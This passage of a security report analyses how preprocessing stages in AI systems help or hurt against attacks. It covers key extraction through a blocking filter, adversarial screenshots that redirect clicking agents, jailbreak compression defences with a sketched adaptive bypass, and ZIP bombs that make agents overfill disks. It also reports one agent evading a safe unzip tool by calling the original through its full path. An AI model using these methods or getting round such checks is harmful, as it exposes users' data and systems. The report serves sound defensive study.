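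To recover a secret, the attacker starts with known text, such as the standard first line of a private encryption key. The attacker then tests possible next tokens, keeps the one the filter blocks and repeats the process. In an experiment with GPT-Neo, an open language model, this recovered about 90 percent of 1,000 private keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average.

The researchers had put these keys only in the filter's index and had never trained GPT-Neo on them, so all the leaked information came from the filter. Training the model with differential privacy therefore wouldn't have helped. An operator can leave passwords and keys out of the index, but the filter then won't stop the model from repeating any that it has memorised. Removing them from the training data as well avoids this problem, provided the operator can find them all.

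### Query filters that reveal what other users sent

Attacks that need hundreds of thousands of queries should be easy to notice, and a service can then stop answering, as Evtimov and colleagues suggested. Some detectors store a fingerprint of every recent query and reject any new query that closely resembles a stored one.

A detector that compares queries across all accounts also reveals what other people have submitted. An attacker who wants to know whether someone has uploaded a certain picture can upload it too. If the service rejects it, the service has probably received that picture, or a very similar one, before. Debenedetti and colleagues tried this attack against a detector of this kind, using 1,000 images that simulated users had submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't, and it classified all 2,000 correctly. The attack exposes what people send to the model while using it, which querying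 the model alone would not reveal.

A service that recognises AI-written text by storing its past answers has a similar problem, because anyone can submit a passage and find out whether the model wrote it for another user.

An operator could compare queries only within each account, which would stop the leak between users. But an attacker could then spread probing queries across many accounts to evade the detector. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest rejecting a query only after a random number of similar ones, so that a single rejection reveals less about any one user. They didn't test this, and it would give an attacker more attempts before the detector responded.

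## Deciding whether a lossy stage is worth its added risk

A lossy stage that stops some attacks can make others easier. Whether the system is safer with the stage depends on who attacks it, how much damage they can do and how much the stage worsens the system for everyone else. A short calculation covers who attacks and shows what an operator needs to measure.

### The break-even share of adaptive attacks

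Four numbers describe how a stage affects one kind of attack:

- a₀ is the attack success rate without the stage.
- a₁ is the success rate of oblivious attacks with the stage in place.
- s is the success rate of adaptive attacks with the stage in place.
- p is the share of attempts that are adaptive.

With the stage in place, the overall success rate is (1 − p) · a₁ + p · s. The stage helps if this is lower than a₀. When a₁ and s are both below a₀, it helps against any mix of attackers. When a₁ is below a₀ but s is above it, the stage helps only if

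p < (a₀ − a₁) / (s − a₁)

Suppose a filter cuts the success rate of oblivious attacks from 75 to 21 percent, while adaptive attacks succeed at a rate of 90 percent. The filter breaks even when adaptive attacks make up (75 − 21) / (90 − 21), or about 78 percent, of attempts. If 20 percent of attempts are adaptive, the overall success rate falls from 75 to about 35 percent.

Even if adaptive attacks always worked, the filter would help until they made up 68 percent of attempts, so the exact value of s matters less here than one might expect. However, p is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate, and it tends to rise. Because p counts attempts rather than people, one persistent attacker can supply most of them. Attackers whose old images stop working have a reason to adapt, and once somebody publishes a tool, others can adapt with little effort.

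Many evaluations never measure s. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites prompts. It distinguishes three kinds of attacker: those who don't know about the defence, those who know that one exists, and those who know the exact rule and can optimise against it. Its experiments cover only attackers who don't know about the defence, and it claims no robustness against those who know the rule.

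Without an adaptive test, an operator should assume that s is high. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports that none of 12 language-model defences withstood strong adaptive attacks. Human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

The value of s can also realistically exceed a₀. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, JPEG compression reduced the size of the change an adaptive attacker needed to fool a classifier.

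### What the formula leaves out

The break-even share does not account for mistakes on ordinary inputs. It also gives every successful attack the same weight, although an unauthorised payment can do much more harm than a wrong photo label.

The largest omission is any attack that exists only because of the stage. A picture that appears only when a resizer shrinks an image can't appear without the resizer, so a₀ for that attack is zero and no value of p makes the stage helpful against it. If a filter prevents 40 successful attacks a year but makes possible a new one that works 80 percent of the time, 50 attempts a year at the new attack cancel the benefit.

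A fuller calculation adds up the kinds of attack k and subtracts the costs:

net benefit = Σₖ nₖ · hₖ · (a₀ₖ − aₖ) − N · c · d − K

Here nₖ is the expected number of attempts, hₖ is the harm from one success, and a₀ₖ and aₖ are the overall success rates without and with the stage. N is the number of ordinary inputs, d is the share of them that the stage turns into mistakes, and c is the harm from one such mistake. K covers everything else, including computing time and new software bugs. An operator will have to guess several of these values, but even rough guesses can show which one determines the decision.

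### A filter in front of an agent that clicks

Some agents operate a computer by reading a screenshot and outputting the coordinates of the point to click. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked two such open models, OS-Atlas and UGround. Both write coordinates as digits on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click by a tenth of the screen, while changing the last digit by one hardly moves it.

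To push a click away from the right button, the attack estimates each coordinate from the model's probabilities:

c = Σⱼ 10^(m − j) · Σᵥ v · pⱼ(v)

The coordinate has m digits, and pⱼ(v) is the probability that digit j has the value v. The attack alters the screenshot to move the position estimated from these probabilities as far as possible from the correct one. The estimate changes smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can follow its gradient.

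Sending the click to a chosen button needs a different method, because the average of the model's predictions for a digit can match the target even when the digit it writes does not. If the model gives 1 a probability of 48 percent, 8 a probability of 16 percent and 9 a probability of 36 percent, the average is 5, but the model writes 1 because it is the most likely digit. The attack therefore raises the probability of each target digit, with the most weight on the hundreds digit.

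The attacker had the models' weights and could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels. Ran and Zhao then applied a filter to the finished images. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and result | No filter | JPEG, quality 75 | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas: correct clicks, no attack | 84.20 | 79.25 | 80.82 |
| OS-Atlas: click pushed away | 75.07 | 19.61 | 20.92 |
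| OS-Atlas: click redirected | 44.86 | 4.55 | 3.12 |
| UGround: correct clicks, no attack | 88.29 | 87.50 | 87.66 |
| UGround: click pushed away | 72.93 | 16.83 | 13.09 |
| UGround: click redirected | 62.67 | 3.75 | 2.25 |

JPEG compression itself probably causes part of the remaining 19.61 percent. The attack rates cover only screenshots that the model originally got right, and JPEG alone makes OS-Atlas miss on at least 6 percent of those.

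These results give a₀ and a₁ but not s. Ran and Zhao built the attack without either filter and state that the test doesn't establish robustness against an attack optimised through the filters. The 90 percent in the example above is therefore an assumption, though a plausible one, since JPEG's benefit disappeared in the *GateDrain* tests once the attacker accounted for JPEG.

Even if every attack is oblivious, the filter's benefit has to outweigh the accuracy lost on ordinary screenshots. With JPEG, OS-Atlas makes about 50 fewer correct clicks per 1,000 ordinary screenshots and about 467 more per 1,000 attacked ones. If all wrong clicks are equally harmful, JPEG is worthwhile only when more than about one screenshot in ten carries an attack, and few operators face a rate close to that.

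If a click caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the share of screenshots that must carry an attack for JPEG to be worth using falls to about one in 950. With UGround, which loses far less accuracy to JPEG, this threshold is about one in 64 even when all wrong clicks do equal harm. Adaptive attacks raise the threshold. If half the attempts on OS-Atlas were adaptive and 90 percent of those succeeded, more than one screenshot in five would have to carry an attack for JPEG to be worth using at equal harm.

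### Compressing a prompt to expose a jailbreak

SecurityLingua, a defensive prompt compressor built by Li and colleagues, avoids much of the accuracy loss by leaving the original prompt in place. Jailbreaks often hide a harmful request in a long story or a string of odd characters. SecurityLingua scores each word by how likely it is to belong to the request and keeps those above 0.5. These words go into the system prompt as a short statement of what the user wants, which the target model receives along with the full prompt.

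Li and colleagues trained the compressor on 221,000 pairs of long and short prompts, almost half of them malicious. They tested it against four kinds of jailbreak on Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The compressor reduced average attack success from 35 to 1 percent, compared with 4 percent for the best alternative, Erase-and-check.

Most of that improvement came from one attack, which searches at random for text that makes the model comply. It succeeded 78 to 93 percent of the time without a defence and 3 to 5 percent with SecurityLingua. In four of the 12 combinations of attack and model, the success rate was zero even without a defence, so no defence could lower it.

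SecurityLingua added little overhead, averaging 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per prompt, while Erase-and-check added about 9,000 tokens. With SecurityLingua, GPT-4's average score on four ordinary benchmarks rose from 69.7 to 72.0, and it refused none of the questions.

Li and colleagues report no attack optimised against the compressor, so s is unknown here too. If we again assume that s is 90 percent, the break-even share would be about 38 percent. This is much lower than in the clicking example because the models resisted more of the attacks to begin with.

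An adaptive attacker could try to push the harmful words below the cutoff, as HardCom did with the price of a Super Bowl commercial, and add a harmless request for the compressor to keep. The target model would then read a false statement of the user's intention in its system prompt, where developers normally put instructions they trust. This might work better than the same jailbreak without the defence, though nobody seems to have tested it, and the model would still have the original prompt, which contradicts the false statement.

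### Damage before the model reads anything

Software has to decode an image file before shrinking it, and a bug in the decoder can endanger the whole machine. In September 2023 Google patched a flaw in libwebp, a widely used library for WebP images. A specially made image could cause the library to write outside the memory reserved for it, and attackers were already exploiting the flaw. Pillow, the image library in many machine-learning pipelines, included libwebp and also needed an update. Accuracy tests can't reveal a risk like this, because the damage doesn't depend on the model's answer.

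A small ZIP file can expand to fill a disk, and an agent usually has to unpack it to find out what it contains. *Step-Zero Attack* (Qin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the path to a ZIP file without further instructions. The file's index listed one item as 64 bytes long, but it expanded to 8 mebibytes (MiB), exceeding a 4 MiB limit that the researchers had set but not mentioned to the agents.

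They tried every combination of seven agent programs and six models. In 32 of the 42 combinations the agent exceeded the limit, and in 26 it did so before the model had read any of the contents. A matching archive with a truthful index and no oversized item never caused an agent to exceed the limit.

Four of the models also unpacked an archive that openly declared its 8 MiB, in all 28 combinations, so the false index was not essential. In seven runs with a 512 MiB item, the agents wrote a median of 512 MiB to disk, which shows that the attacker can choose how much they write. Exceeding 4 MiB is harmless on most computers, so the main result measures how readily agents unpack files of unknown size.

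A preprocessing stage can add risk without being lossy. Unpacking a ZIP file, for example, loses no information, and neither does decoding a WebP image without errors. Operators who consider only the detail a stage discards will miss these risks.

### Removing a change that someone wanted

A filter that erases small changes to an image erases them whether an attacker or the photo's owner made them. Some people add a faint pattern to their photos before sharing them so that AI editors fail to produce a convincing forgery. This is the same technique used to make adversarial examples, with the photo's owner in the attacker's position.

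Resizing removes much of this protection. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, calculate that if the pattern resembles random noise and the editor shrinks the photo by a factor of s along each side, only 1/s² of the pattern's energy survives. Shrinking a 12-megapixel photo to 0.75 megapixels reduces each side by a factor of 4, so about 6 percent of the energy remains.

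The measure of protection was how different an edit of the protected photo looked from an edit of the unprotected original, with 0 meaning identical. In a small test with 2-megapixel photos, a noise-like pattern scored 0.157 at full size, 0.077 at half the width and height, and 0.044 at a third.

SRIM optimises the protective pattern it adds to a photo for whichever image size currently has the weakest protection. On one editor, its protection score at the least favourable size was 0.463, compared with 0.192 for the best published method. In another test, with 40 photos, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut SRIM's score from 0.398 to 0.150. An image service that recompresses every upload for its own security may therefore make its users' photos easier to forge. Sanitisers create a similar conflict when they delete the invisible characters that CAPE adds to protect a web page.

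### Stages an operator can remove

Removing an unneeded stage is the simplest protection. The collisions, planted pictures and compression-specific failures in this report each depend on a particular stage, so removing that stage prevents them. The table separates the stages an operator can remove from those the model requires.

| Stage | Can the operator remove it? | Ways to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
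| Decoding a file | No | Accept fewer formats and isolate the decoder |
| Shrinking an image that exceeds the model's limit | No | Reject oversized images or use anti-aliasing |
| Shrinking an image to save money | Yes | Send full-size images for important decisions |
| Dropping visual tokens | Usually | Keep all tokens for important decisions |
| Compressing a prompt that already fits | Yes | Compress only material that isn't essential |
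| Summarising a history that no longer fits | No | Store the rules separately and choose the summariser with care |
| JPEG, blur or purification as a defence | Yes | Keep it only if it survives an adaptive test |

When the model requires a stage, a₀ has no practical meaning, because the system can't run without that stage. The operator can use the same calculation to compare two versions of the stage, with one version's overall success rate in place of a₀. Anti-aliased resizing slightly reduces accuracy compared with nearest-neighbour resizing but prevents most hidden pictures, so it will usually be the better choice.

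A system that rejects oversized images still lets users shrink a picture themselves and look at the result before they send it. This helps little when an agent collects images from the web by itself, and some documents become unreadable at the size the model accepts.

Removing a lossy stage also doesn't fix weaknesses in the model itself. An agent that obeys visible instructions in an image will obey them whether or not the image is resized.

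### Checking the version that the model reads

As with normalised text, the check should come after the last lossy stage, and the model should receive exactly the version that passed, so that nothing new can appear after the check. This is harder when the checker is a model with its own resizer, because it may then check a third version of the image.

This check can't detect content that has already been removed. If a resizer has erased the third band in an AliasForge diagram or a compressor has removed a price, the output may look normal, so finding the loss requires a comparison with the original. ScaleGuard does this for text in images by comparing several sizes, but it looks for text that appears rather than text that disappears.

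For a broader comparison, developers can run the same inputs with the stage on and off at every setting the live service uses. The four-answer test applied to CIRA works for any stage they can switch off.

The comparison is much weaker as a live alarm. It requires running the model twice, which may use more resources than the stage saves, and harmless inputs can also produce different answers in the two runs. In Ran and Zhao's test, JPEG alone lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy by 4.95 points. If one screenshot in 1,000 carried an attack, an alarm based on disagreement would go off for about 50 harmless screenshots for every attacked one, and probably more. That false-alarm rate could be tolerable before a bank transfer but not before every click. The comparison also misses any attack that produces the same wrong answer in both runs.

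### Separating trusted text and dangerous files

Separate length limits and Constraint Pinning both keep untrusted content from crowding out an agent's rules. Both work best with a short list of rules, since a text as long as a company handbook would itself need compressing. Operators should also watch for untrusted text entering the system prompt. SecurityLingua copies words there from the user's prompt, so its adopters should clearly mark those words as a description of untrusted input.

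Decoders and archive tools are best run in a separate process with no network access, access to few files, and fixed limits on memory, time and output. An attacker who takes over the decoder with a malicious file then has little to steal or damage. The output limit needs to count the bytes the tool actually produces. When Qin and colleagues tried a check that relied on the sizes declared in the archive, agents still exceeded the disk limit in all 28 runs where the attacker falsified every declared size.

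Their own tool counts bytes as it unpacks and saves nothing if the total would exceed the limit. When they offered it alongside the ordinary tools, agents used it in five of 28 runs and exceeded the limit in all 28. When it replaced the standard unzip command, none of the 28 runs exceeded the limit. On a task that required unpacking a project and running its tests, agents succeeded in 25 of 28 runs with the replacement and 23 without it.

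In another test, one agent program bypassed the replacement by calling the original unzip through its full path. An operating-system limit, such as a disk quota, would prevent this, though it can leave a half-unpacked folder behind. The replacement also limits each call separately, so several archives can still fill a disk together. Isolating the decoder protects only the machine, because even a perfectly isolated decoder will still output a picture with a hidden instruction in it.

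### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Some attacks will get through every stage, so ordinary software should decide which actions the model may take and what may leave the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that worked throughout used application code to check each response before it reached the user, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

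In a smaller test, reported in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), limits on authority held against all 12 attempts by adaptive attackers to authorise an action. The attackers sometimes got past the system's text-based defence, but only to change the task or format, for example to get a translation or a haiku. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but the paper also gives a formal proof of the limit on authority.

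A limit of this kind lowers the harm hₖ from a successful attack, including one nobody has thought of yet, regardless of p or how well the attacker knows the preprocessing. *GateDrain* proposes cost-per-client limits, which limit computing bills in the same way.

Software can block only actions it can detect as wrong. A response filter that searches for known passwords won't catch a false account number, and blocking a response may confirm an attacker's guess at a password. In one of Ran and Zhao's examples, the altered screenshot moved a click from the quantity field of a web shop to the checkout button. The agent needs permission to click both. A confirmation request before payment would give the user a chance to stop the order, if it shows what the agent is about to buy.
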